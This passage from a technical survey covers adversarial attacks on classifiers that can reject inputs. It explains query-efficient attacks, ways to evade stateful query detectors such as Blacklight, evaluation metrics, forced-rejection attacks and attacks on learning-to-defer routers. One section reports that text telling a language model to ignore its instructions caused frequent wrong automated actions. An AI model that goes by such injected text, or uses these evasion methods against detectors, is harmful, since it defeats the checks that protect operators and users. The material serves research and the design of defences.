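The same attack works for any yes-or-no question. When the system openly rejects inputs, the attacker can ask "is the image accepted *and* labelled cat?" and treat both "rejected" and "dog" as a no. With the 70% confidence rule from the earlier dog-and-cat example, a band of rejected images separates the dogs from the accepted cats. The attack follows the edge of that band where "cat" has a probability of 70%. The algorithm stays the same, but it has to start from a cat photograph that the system accepts, and it will usually end with a larger change. The attacker doesn't need to know what the detector measures, but will need more queries if the detector gives random answers near its threshold.

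Hiding rejections helps the defender most against this kind of attack. An attacker who can't see them follows the ordinary boundary between dog and cat and ends with an image right next to it, which the confidence rule rejects. An attacker who suspects a hidden rejection rule can push the image further into the "cat" region, but has no direct way to tell how far is enough.

### A confidence gate with the score in view

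Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, tested language models that answer a fixed question about a text by choosing from set options and give a confidence with each answer. Web services often act on confident answers automatically and send the rest to a person, an arrangement called a confidence gate. The attacker writes part of the text, sees both the answer and its confidence, and gets a limited number of queries per question, 96 for most of the methods that insert new text. Another language model proposes edits and uses the returned scores to improve them.

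Hu and colleagues mainly targeted Jev, a commercial model, with the gate at 0.8. They selected questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers still passed the gate and none were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% passed, and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests led to a wrong automatic action. The 13.8% is an average over twelve attack methods, some of which barely work, and a real attacker would pick an effective one. When the inserted text told the model to ignore its instructions, about 41% of requests ended in a wrong action. Raising the gate to 0.99 cut the error rate among passing answers to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of answers then passed.

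The basic design is sound. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that the model got right, and they re-ran unchanged questions to measure random errors, which came to 0.17%. The weakest part is the use of language models to check that an edit hadn't changed the correct answer. On 52 successful attacks, the first round of checks agreed with another model's labels only 75% of the time, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. The test shows that a confidence gate can fail after a modest number of queries. An attacker who aimed for high confidence would probably do better than these figures suggest, because Hu and colleagues stopped each search once an answer was wrong by a small margin and never tried to pass the gate.

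### Query budgets and flag budgets

The number of queries therefore belongs in the threat model, next to the perturbation budget. Attacks differ widely in how many they need. The first decision-based attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured a median of 328 queries for RayS, a later decision-based attack, at an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255. Money is rarely the obstacle, since even 100,000 queries cost no more than $150 at the prices Feng and colleagues quote, $1 to $1.50 per thousand.

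Getting caught can cost more. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query *flagged* if the classifier puts it in the category that the system exists to filter out, such as nudity. Too many flagged uploads can get an account suspended. They write the attacker's cost as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where each $Q$ is a number of queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. The same formula fits a system that penalises users for rejected inputs. In every attack they measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, since a search for a boundary keeps landing on both sides of it.

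An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by approaching the boundary only from the safe side. Suppose there are 1,000 possible positions between the two photographs. A binary search takes about ten queries, and about five get flagged. Moving one position at a time takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last gets flagged. A compromise is to move in steps of about 32 positions, then search the final interval one position at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, with two flagged. Using such searches, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. On a commercial nudity detector, they needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, though the changes to the images were noticeable.

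Harmless queries also use up an attacker's resources, and the stealthiest of these attacks used up to 1,400 times as many of them as the original version. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after roughly five to ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged posts and a million harmless ones would use up ten accounts for the flagged posts and about 400 for the harmless ones, if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit. The paper's search method lets the attacker specify that a flagged query counts $c$ times as much as a harmless one. It then divides each interval in the ratio $1:c$, which gives a binary search when the two count equally and more cautious steps as $c$ grows. The paper reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

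Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. For a system with a rejection stage, a usable threat model might allow the attacker 10,000 queries from ten accounts, with at most 100 rejected, and specify that each query returns either a label or "rejected".

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

All of these attacks send long runs of nearly identical images, which few honest users do. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for such runs instead of judging each image alone. It uses a small neural network, trained to give similar-looking images similar outputs, to turn each incoming image into a list of 256 numbers. The system stores these lists for each account and computes the average distance from a new image to the 50 closest earlier ones. If the average falls below a threshold, the system cancels the account.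 The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would be flagged if they arrived in random order. They also suggest delaying the ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it.

Unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but label-only NES set off the detector 6,377 times per image and the boundary-walking attack 288 times. The attacker loses an account with each detection. Chen and colleagues then tried disguising the queries with changes such as rotation and brightness shifts, and NES still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. They acknowledge that the detector can't detect transfer attacks, which are computed elsewhere and need no trial queries.

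*Blacklight* (2020) presents a detector of the same name that compares queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping segments, and turns each segment into a short code called a hash. Blacklight rejects a query if too many of its hashes match those of one earlier query. In the original tests, every attack had a success rate of 0%.

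Feng and colleagues exploited those rejections to measure how similar two queries could be before Blacklight rejected them. Their method sends copies of an image with random noise, counts the rejections, and adjusts the noise to find the weakest level at which most copies get through. It uses the weakest level because widely scattered queries give poor gradient estimates. The attack then runs as usual with noise and steps of that size, and draws a new query whenever one is rejected. The table gives some of the strongest results, including those against two other detectors, PIHA, which uses a different image hash, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier.

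| Detector | Data | Attack | Attacker sees | Success before | Success after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | NES | Scores | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | SurFree | Labels | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | SurFree | Labels | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 100% | 985 |

HopSkipJump did less well, succeeding only 50% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet and using more than 27,000 queries. But a defender has to stop the best attack, and stricter settings didn't do that. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

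Feng and colleagues attacked Chen's detector, which bans accounts, by running ordinary attacks from several accounts. NES needed 18 accounts and a faster attack needed two. The 2019 study recorded thousands of detections, but in both studies the attacker lost roughly one account per 50 queries. The later study's totals were lower because its attacks, some of which had access to scores, needed far fewer queries.

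Later attacks have also evaded Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) describes an attack whose queries vary so much that Blacklight detected none of its runs on ImageNet, though it detected nearly all runs of the competing attacks. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) evaded Blacklight by shifting one random pixel in each segment just enough to change the segment's hash.

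Lee and colleagues also propose a replacement. It searches more broadly for similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's scores for them follow a trend over time, as they should when an attacker builds each query on the last. The trend check is meant to avoid flagging innocent runs of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. In their ImageNet tests, an average of 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were innocent, compared with 6% for the new detector. They shuffled the camera stills in those tests, which would have hidden any gradual change in the scene, but a separate test on successive stills produced no false alarms. Lee and colleagues report that the detector also withstands the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues. But that method adapts only to the similarity check, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who also reorders queries or adds decoys to break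 up the trend.

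## How a successful attack is counted

Under any threat model, a test ends with a count of the inputs on which the attack worked. Papers use different counting rules, and the same test of the same system can yield a robust accuracy of 62% or 22% depending on the rule.

### Robust risk with rejection

Tramèr defines a measure that he calls robust risk with detection. An input counts as an error if the system misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or if it accepts some version within the perturbation budget under a wrong label. In symbols,

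$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it isn't. Because of the maximum, the attack counts as successful on an input if any allowed version succeeds. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. *Robust accuracy with rejection* is one minus this risk.

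Because the system must also accept the clean version of an input and label it correctly, robust accuracy can't exceed the share of clean inputs that meet this condition. A system that rejects everything therefore has a robust accuracy of 0% instead of 100%. A system can still reject every altered input without lowering its robust accuracy, so Chen and colleagues would penalize some of those rejections.

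A test can't try every allowed version of an input. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes up to about $10^{3780}$ images. If an attack finds one that the system accepts under a wrong label, the system fails on that input, but if it finds none, one may still exist. The robust accuracy measured with any finite attack is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Only a mathematical proof that covers every allowed version can guarantee a lower bound.

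Testers can tighten the bound by combining attacks image by image. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts on the photographs of house numbers, and for each photograph kept only the attacked version with the highest confidence. Their method had an error rate of 23.6% under the best single run and the 39.1% given earlier under the combination. For the comparison network, which they trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images with their correct labels, the rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Combining the attacks therefore reduced their method's lead from 28.5 points to 16.9.

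Chen and colleagues later measured a robust risk of 54.7% for the same method on the same dataset. They counted an image as lost if any attack in their collection succeeded on it with any settings. Part of the increase comes from a slightly larger budget and from counting rejected clean images as errors, but they also attribute the method's poor results to stronger attacks.

### One attack, four figures

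Suppose a tester runs a system on 1,000 clean images. It accepts 920 with the right label, accepts 30 with a wrong label and rejects 50. The tester then attacks the 920, since the other 80 already count as errors. The system now accepts 300 of them with a wrong label, accepts 220 with the right label and rejects 400. The bare model misclassifies all 400 of the rejected images. A paper could report any of these figures:

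| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | (220 + 400) / 1,000 | Robust accuracy with rejection: how often the system is right on the clean image and gives no wrong answer under attack |
| 22% | 220 / 1,000 | Robust accuracy if a rejection counts as an error: how often the system still gives the right answer under attack |
| 57% | 400 / (400 + 300) | Detection rate: how many of the attacked images that fool the bare model get rejected |
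| 42% | 220 / (220 + 300) | Accuracy on accepted inputs: how often an answer is right when the system gives one under attack |

The 62% figure suits a system that can easily pass rejected inputs to a person, while the 22% figure suits one that has to act on every input. The 22% figure is probably too high, though, because the attacker was trying to get wrong answers accepted. An attacker who wanted only rejections might have caused some of the remaining 220 images to be rejected as well.

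The detection rate leaves out the 220 images whose label the attack failed to change, so it can fall when a system improves. A hypothetical second system has the same clean results but a bare model that is harder to fool. After the attack, it accepts 770 images with the right label, accepts 100 with a wrong one and rejects 50. Its detection rate is 33%, but its robust accuracy with rejection is 82%.

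The 42% figure applies only when an attacker has altered every input. On clean images, 97% of this system's answers are right (920 of 950), and the rate would be similar for a service that is rarely attacked.

### Detection rates at a fixed false positive rate

Papers about detectors often report only how well the detector separates clean from attacked inputs. Carlini and Wagner warn that accuracy alone does not show this, since a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, such a detector could catch 20% of attacks and reject no clean images, or catch every attack and reject 80% of clean images.

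The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1% or 5%, and report the *true positive rate*, the share of attacked inputs that the detector catches. The choice of rate can matter a lot. On images of house numbers, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far caught 24.8% of PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 41.7% at 5%.

A true positive rate also depends on which attacked images the tester includes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far include an image only if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack and gave it the attacker's chosen label afterwards, so theirs is the same kind of rate as the 57% in the worked example. Leaving out the failed attacks makes little difference here, because at least 96.4% of attempts produced the chosen label. It would matter much more for a bare model that resists many attacks.

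*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) measures the attacker's success with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold gives a false positive rate of N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the image the wrong label the attacker chose and the detector accepts the image. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images got the chosen label and the detector caught none of them, or that all the images got it and the detector caught 6%. In the worked example, the system rejects 5% of clean images and 300 of the 920 attacks succeed, so the SR@5 would be 33% if the attacks were targeted.

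Bryniarski and colleagues also report SR@50, the attack success rate against a system that rejects half of its clean inputs. Such a system would be impractical, but SR@50 shows whether a stricter threshold could make the detector effective. One of their four detectors relies on "honeypots", weaknesses planted in the classifier to lure attackers into making changes that the detector recognises. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. With the same budget, Bryniarski and colleagues reached an SR@5 of 100% and an SR@50 of 93%.

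### What the area under the ROC curve can hide

The area under the ROC curve summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Most of those thresholds are useless in practice. Suppose every attacked image scores higher than 75% of the clean images and lower than the other 25%. The area is 75%, which looks respectable. But the system can't catch any attacks without rejecting a quarter of its clean inputs, so at a false positive rate of 5% it catches none.

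Something similar happened to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. The table compares two kinds of attack on the house-number images, both of which took the verifier into account. The verifier had trained on one kind, PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget, but not on the other.

| Attack | Area under the ROC curve | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ budget | 80.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
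| Carlini–Wagner style, $L_2$ budget | 71.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The areas differ by about nine points, while the detection rates at 5% differ by a factor of more than 17. A detector that rejected 5% of all inputs at random would have caught 5% of the attacks, so at that threshold the verifier did worse than chance against the $L_2$ attack. The failure is easy to see because Vashagh and Razavi-Far published all three measures.

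Stutz and colleagues don't report the area under the ROC curve because rejecting a large share of correctly classified clean images would be unacceptable. Plotting the whole curve is still useful if the reader focuses on low false positive rates. The honeypot detector's curve rises above the line for random guessing only at false positive rates over 70%.

### Risk-coverage curves

Research on classifiers with a reject option, also called selective classification, mostly assumes that there is no attacker. Its standard plot is the risk-coverage curve. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a tester ranks the inputs by rejection score, accepts them one at a time starting from the lowest score, and recomputes the risk after each one.

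Some papers plot accuracy against the rejection rate instead, which conveys the same information. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) does this for two rejection scores on a breast cancer dataset. The areas under the two curves were almost equal, at 0.9968 and 0.9961, but the curves crossed, so the better score depended on how many inputs the system was allowed to reject.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) plots such curves for image classifiers under AutoAttack. Networks trained with three earlier methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked CIFAR-10 images while keeping the risk at 5%. These figures are probably optimistic, because AutoAttack is designed to produce any wrong label, not to lower the rejection score.

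Sournac and colleagues also report an ROC area, but theirs measures how well the rejection score separates wrong answers from right ones, rather than attacked inputs from clean ones. A classifier that is almost always wrong can therefore have a high area. When they removed one part of their training method, the network's accuracy under attack fell to 0.96%, yet the area was 90.6% because the few right answers mostly had lower rejection scores than the wrong ones.

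Partly for this reason, they prefer a summary called AUGRC, which is the share of *all* inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over levels of coverage. A classifier that is always wrong scores 50%, and the failed network scored 49.1%.

### From error rates to robust risk

Many papers on detectors don't report robust risk, so Tramèr estimates it from the figures that they do report:

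$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of attacked inputs that the detector misses at the same threshold. The clean error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Tramèr applied the formula to a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, which had a clean error of 5% and missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of at most 20%. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56%.

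The formula can overestimate robust risk because it can count one input several times. In the worked example, suppose the bare model misclassifies 20 of the 50 clean images that the system rejects. Its clean error is then 5%, counting those 20 images and the 30 misclassified clean images that the system accepts. The false positive rate is also 5%, and the false negative rate is 43%, since the detector missed 300 of the 700 images that fooled the bare model. These three rates add up to 53%, while the measured robust risk is 38%.

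Two of the extra 15 points come from the 20 images counted in both the clean error and the false positive rate. The other 13 come from applying the 43% to all 1,000 images, including the 220 whose label the attack never changed and the 80 that were already errors before the attack.

This pessimism suited Tramèr's purpose, which was to show that many detectors' claims were implausibly strong compared with results for classifiers that can't reject. An exact count would have made the claims look stronger still. But the formula's result is only as accurate as the false negative rate used in it. Many designers measured that rate against a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats such results as an approximation of the worst case. He couldn't derive a useful bound for papers that gave only an ROC area, because the area doesn't determine the two error rates at any particular threshold.

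### Choosing the threshold on attacked data

If a tester picks the threshold that best separates clean images from attacked ones in the test, the threshold is fitted to that attack, and a different attack may produce lower scores. The best threshold also depends on the proportion of attacked images in the test, which is usually far higher than in real use.

For example, a strict threshold might catch 90% of attacks and reject 15% of clean images, while a looser one might catch 70% and reject 5%. On a test set that is half attacked, the strict threshold is right 87.5% of the time and the looser one 82.5%, so the tester picks the strict one. In the earlier example of a service that receives 10,000 clean photographs and 20 attacked ones a day, the strict threshold would catch four more attacks a day than the looser one but refuse 1,000 more clean photographs.

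Stutz and colleagues avoid both problems by setting the threshold on 1,000 clean images and attacking a different 1,000. Their 1% limit covers only clean images that the classifier labels correctly, and Chen and colleagues set their thresholds the same way. This gives a lower rejection rate than counting all clean images. The system in the worked example rejects 50 of 1,000 clean images, or 5%, but only 30 of the 950 that its bare model labels correctly, or 3.2%.

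Risk-coverage curves can lead to the same mistake. To find the point with 5% risk under attack, Sournac and colleagues needed attacked images with known labels, which an operator wouldn't have when setting the threshold. The comparison between training methods is still fair because each gets the same advantage, but the coverage at that point doesn't predict how a deployed system would perform. With its threshold fixed, the system in the worked example answers 95% of clean images and 57% of attacked ones (520 of 920), and 58% of its answers under attack are wrong.

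### Leaving rejected inputs out of the denominator

Another faulty procedure is to attack the classifier alone, pass the resulting images to the rejection stage, discard the ones it rejects, and report the accuracy on the rest.

Suppose the tester does this with the system from the worked example. The attack changes the label of the same 700 images but stops just past the boundary, so the rejection stage rejects 690 of them. The system accepts 230 images and labels 220 of them correctly. The paper reports 96% accuracy under attack without mentioning that the system answered only a quarter of the attacked images.

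Putting the rejected images back into the denominator only partly fixes the test. Robust accuracy with rejection would be 91%, compared with 62% in the original example. By definition, an attack succeeds if *any* allowed version of an image gets a wrong answer accepted, but this attacker stopped at the first version that changed the label. The attacker should count a rejected image as one failed attempt and keep searching.

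Stutz and colleagues also leave some inputs out of their denominator, but with much less effect. They count only inputs that have at least one accepted version within the budget, including the clean image itself. Their threshold accepts about 99% of correctly classified clean images, so very few of those are excluded. For the system in the worked example, this denominator would be at least 950, compared with 520 for the 42% figure.

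## Attacks that force the classifier to reject

Some attackers want the classifier to reject an input rather than misclassify it. In a *forced rejection* attack, the attacker takes an input that the classifier would have labeled correctly and alters it until the classifier rejects it. Robust accuracy with rejection doesn't measure these attacks, because rejecting an altered input doesn't count as an error.

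Researchers adopted that rule because they judged that refusals do little harm. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) observe in *Playing it Safe* that a classifier may acceptably abstain on an adversarial example in many applications. Miller and colleagues add that a refusal can trigger a cautious action where a class label would trigger a drastic one, such as a medical treatment or a financial transaction. The rule is reasonable when, for example, a refusal makes a bank delay a transfer for an hour while somebody checks it.

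### What a refusal costs on the road

A metric that counts every rejection of an adversarial input as a success for the defence is poorly suited to a car that responds to a rejection by handing control back to its driver. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 150 metres if the driver needs five seconds to take over. An attacker who put faint marks on a road sign could force this handover in every passing car, and the metric would count each rejection as a success.

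When driverless cars are unsure, they generally stop and ask for remote help, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). On December 20, 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled, that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Nobody was attacking the cars, so these figures don't measure what forced rejection could do, but they show that requests that are harmless individually can cause harm when hundreds arrive together. Waymo responded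 by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would proceed "more decisively".

### Charging for refusals by the size of the change

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen and colleagues put a price on each refusal. Their *rejection loss* $\ell(r)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $r$, the distance between the altered input and the clean one. It may fall as $r$ grows but never rise. They reason that a slightly altered image is still easy to classify, so the system should answer it, while a heavily altered one may be impossible to classify correctly, and then refusing is the best option. They use two forms:

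$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = \mathbb{1}\{r \le \alpha_0\epsilon\} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With a budget of 8 pixel levels and $\alpha_0 = 0.25$, the step loss gives the full penalty for rejecting an input changed by up to 2 levels and no penalty for rejecting one changed by more. The ramp loss decreases gradually as the change grows. For a change of 4 levels, the penalty for rejection is 0.5 with $t = 1$ and 0.06 with $t = 4$.

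The *total robust loss* assumes that the attacker does whatever costs the system most on each input:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \max\Big(\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) = \bot\}\,\ell(d(x,\hat{x}))\Big)\right]$$

The classifier incurs a loss of 1 when it accepts an input and misclassifies it. If the attacker can't cause this, the best alternative is the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects, because rejecting small perturbations incurs the highest rejection loss.

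The size of a perturbation is a crude guide to the harm a rejection causes. If a rejection makes a car stop on a motorway, the danger is the same whether the attacker changed the pixels by one level or eight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for rejection could also depend on the input itself, but leave that to later work.

### The robustness curve

Testers often don't know what a refusal will cost the eventual user. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error at several values of $\alpha$, a fraction of the budget within which a refusal counts as an error:

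$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{rej}}(f,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max\Big(\max_{d(x,x') \le \alpha\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x') \neq y\},\ \max_{d(x,x'') \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\}\}\Big)\right]$$

The first term covers small changes, for which only the correct answer is acceptable. The second covers the whole budget, where rejection is also acceptable. The *robustness curve* plots one minus this error against $\alpha$.

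At $\alpha = 0$, the only $x'$ within reach is the clean input, so the system must answer that input correctly and must not accept a wrong answer anywhere in the budget. This is robust risk with rejection. At $\alpha = 1$, the second term is redundant because the first covers the whole budget and already includes every accepted wrong answer. The curve then gives ordinary robust risk, with every refusal counted as an error. In the earlier worked example, 62% is the curve's value at $\alpha = 0$, but 22% is only an upper limit on its value at $\alpha = 1$, because that attacker wasn't trying to cause refusals.

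The total robust loss can be computed from the error curve. For a step loss, it equals the error at $\alpha = \alpha_0$, and for a ramp loss with $t = 1$, it equals the area under the curve. If rejecting any altered image has the same loss $c$, and rejecting a clean one has a loss of 1, the total is $(1-c)$ times the error at $\alpha = 0$ plus $c$ times the error at $\alpha = 1$. This loss probably suits the driving example better than either loss Chen and colleagues tested.

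### A defence that refuses almost anything altered

The end of the curve at $\alpha = 0$ can fail to show how often a classifier rejects slightly altered images, as happens with CCAT, the confidence-calibrated training method of Stutz and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits with a budget of 0.4, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test points, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel changed by more than 0.02, which is a twentieth of the budget, or about 5 grey levels out of 255.

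The error was 24.5% at $\alpha = 0$ and 25.2% at $\alpha = 0.01$, which allows changes of about one grey level. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it was 99.4%. The likely cause is the training method, which is designed to lower the network's confidence in altered images.

The choice of rejection loss can also change which defence looks best. The table gives total robust losses on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. RCD has an extra class for rejection, and CPR rejects an image if a short search around it finds a different label.

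| Defence | Refusing altered images is free | Step, $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ | Ramp, $t = 4$ | Ramp, $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| RCD | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.295 |

CPR, which Chen and colleagues designed, has the lowest loss in the first three columns. In the last column it does worse than RCD and the plain confidence threshold, because it tends to reject large changes and this ramp still penalizes those rejections substantially. RCD's loss is the same in every column. It rejected none of the clean test digits, so it may reject very little in general, but Chen and colleagues ran only one attack designed to force it to reject, and a better attack might have caused more rejections.

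On colour photographs with a budget of 8 levels, $\alpha = 0.05$ allows a change of 0.4 of a level, which an ordinary image file can't store. An attacker who has to submit such files can't change the image until $\alpha$ reaches 0.125, which allows one full level. But CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 was still 100% at $\alpha = 0.2$, which is above that threshold.

### Searching for refusals

The dog-and-cat classifier from the opening section accepts an answer only if one class leads the other by at least 0.85. Suppose it gives a photograph of a dog a lead of 3.5 for "dog". To get "cat" accepted, an attacker has to change this to a lead of 0.85 for "cat", a shift of 4.35. Forcing a rejection requires only reducing the lead for "dog" to just below 0.85, a shift of a little over 2.65, or about 61% as far.

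The same holds with more classes, as long as the required confidence is above 50% and the network's probabilities change continuously. On the straight line from an input accepted with the right answer to one accepted with a wrong answer, no class reaches the required confidence at some point. So an attacker who can get a wrong answer accepted can also force a rejection with a smaller change.

Widening the rejection band around a classifier's boundary makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted and easier to force a refusal. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for two classes, using a classifier that rejects everything within a set distance of its boundary. With a budget of 8 levels and a band 2 levels wide on each side, an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only for images that start within 6 levels of the boundary, compared with 8 without the band.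 An attacker who wants refusals and may use the whole budget can reach images up to 10 levels away.

A refusal-seeking attack can use the same kind of search as PGD, with a different objective and a budget of $\alpha\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$. Against a confidence threshold, Chen and colleagues lower the largest class probability, whichever class it belongs to. Against an extra rejection class, they raise the probability of that class. CPR compares the label of an image $z$ with the label of $T(z)$, the nearby image that its own search finds, so one attack looks for a disagreement by maximising

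$$\log h_j(z) - \log h_j(T(z))$$

where $h_j$ is the probability of class $j$. The attack tries every class and keeps the best result. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker changes the minus sign to a plus, so that both images get the same wrong label.

Chen and colleagues tested CPR against three attacks designed to make it reject inputs. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. TRADES is another way of training a network on attacked images.

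| Dataset and training | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$, low confidence on $z$ | $\alpha = 1$, low confidence on $z$ and $T(z)$ | $\alpha = 1$, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 96.1 | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 95.8 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 56.7 | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 57.1 | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

The disagreement attack was the strongest of the three on one MNIST network and the weakest on the other. On the first network, a tester who used only this attack would have reported 65.8%, while another attack reached 12.3%.

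A full evaluation therefore runs several attacks of both kinds and counts an error on an input if any attack finds a perturbation within $\alpha\epsilon$ that the classifier rejects, or one within $\epsilon$ that it accepts and misclassifies. This combined error can't be calculated from the separate error rates alone. If attacks cause accepted wrong answers on 30% of inputs and rejections on 20%, the combined error could be anything from 30% to 50%, depending on how many inputs are in both groups. Chen and colleagues ran each of their own attacks for 200 steps from five random starts, with three step sizes.

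### Attacks on systems that defer to experts

In a *learning-to-defer* system, a refused input goes to a particular expert, who may be a person or another model. A *router* learns which inputs the main model should answer and which expert should get each of the others. An attacker can exploit the router by choosing where an input goes. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a specialist doctor who is paid per case and has an accomplice steer extra cases their way.

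They studied systems in which the main model and the experts are already trained and only the router learns. Their untargeted attack maximises the router's loss, while the targeted one pushes an input towards a chosen expert. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they simulated three experts who were right 94% of the time on their own categories. The attacker knew that the third expert covered only a few categories. The attack affects only the router, and the experts answer as they would for the clean image.

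| System | Clean | Untargeted attack | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 | Sent to weak expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| Router trained to resist attacks | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

The second router's training penalises changes in its scores when an input moves within the budget. The router lost about six points of clean accuracy but kept most of its remaining accuracy when attackers tried to steer inputs. On an object-detection task, the untargeted attack cut the ordinary system's average precision from 44.4 to 9.7, while the resistant system scored 39.0 under the same attack.

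Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked systems that learn to classify and defer together. Each expert is an extra output alongside the classes, so an attacker can target "send to expert 2" as if it were a label. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 82.7% without an attack to 27.5% under an untargeted attack and 19.8% under one aimed at a random output. Their resistant version scored 75.6%, 52.0% and 68.7%, respectively. Ten of the thirteen outputs were ordinary classes, so the random-target results are weaker evidence about deferral than they appear.

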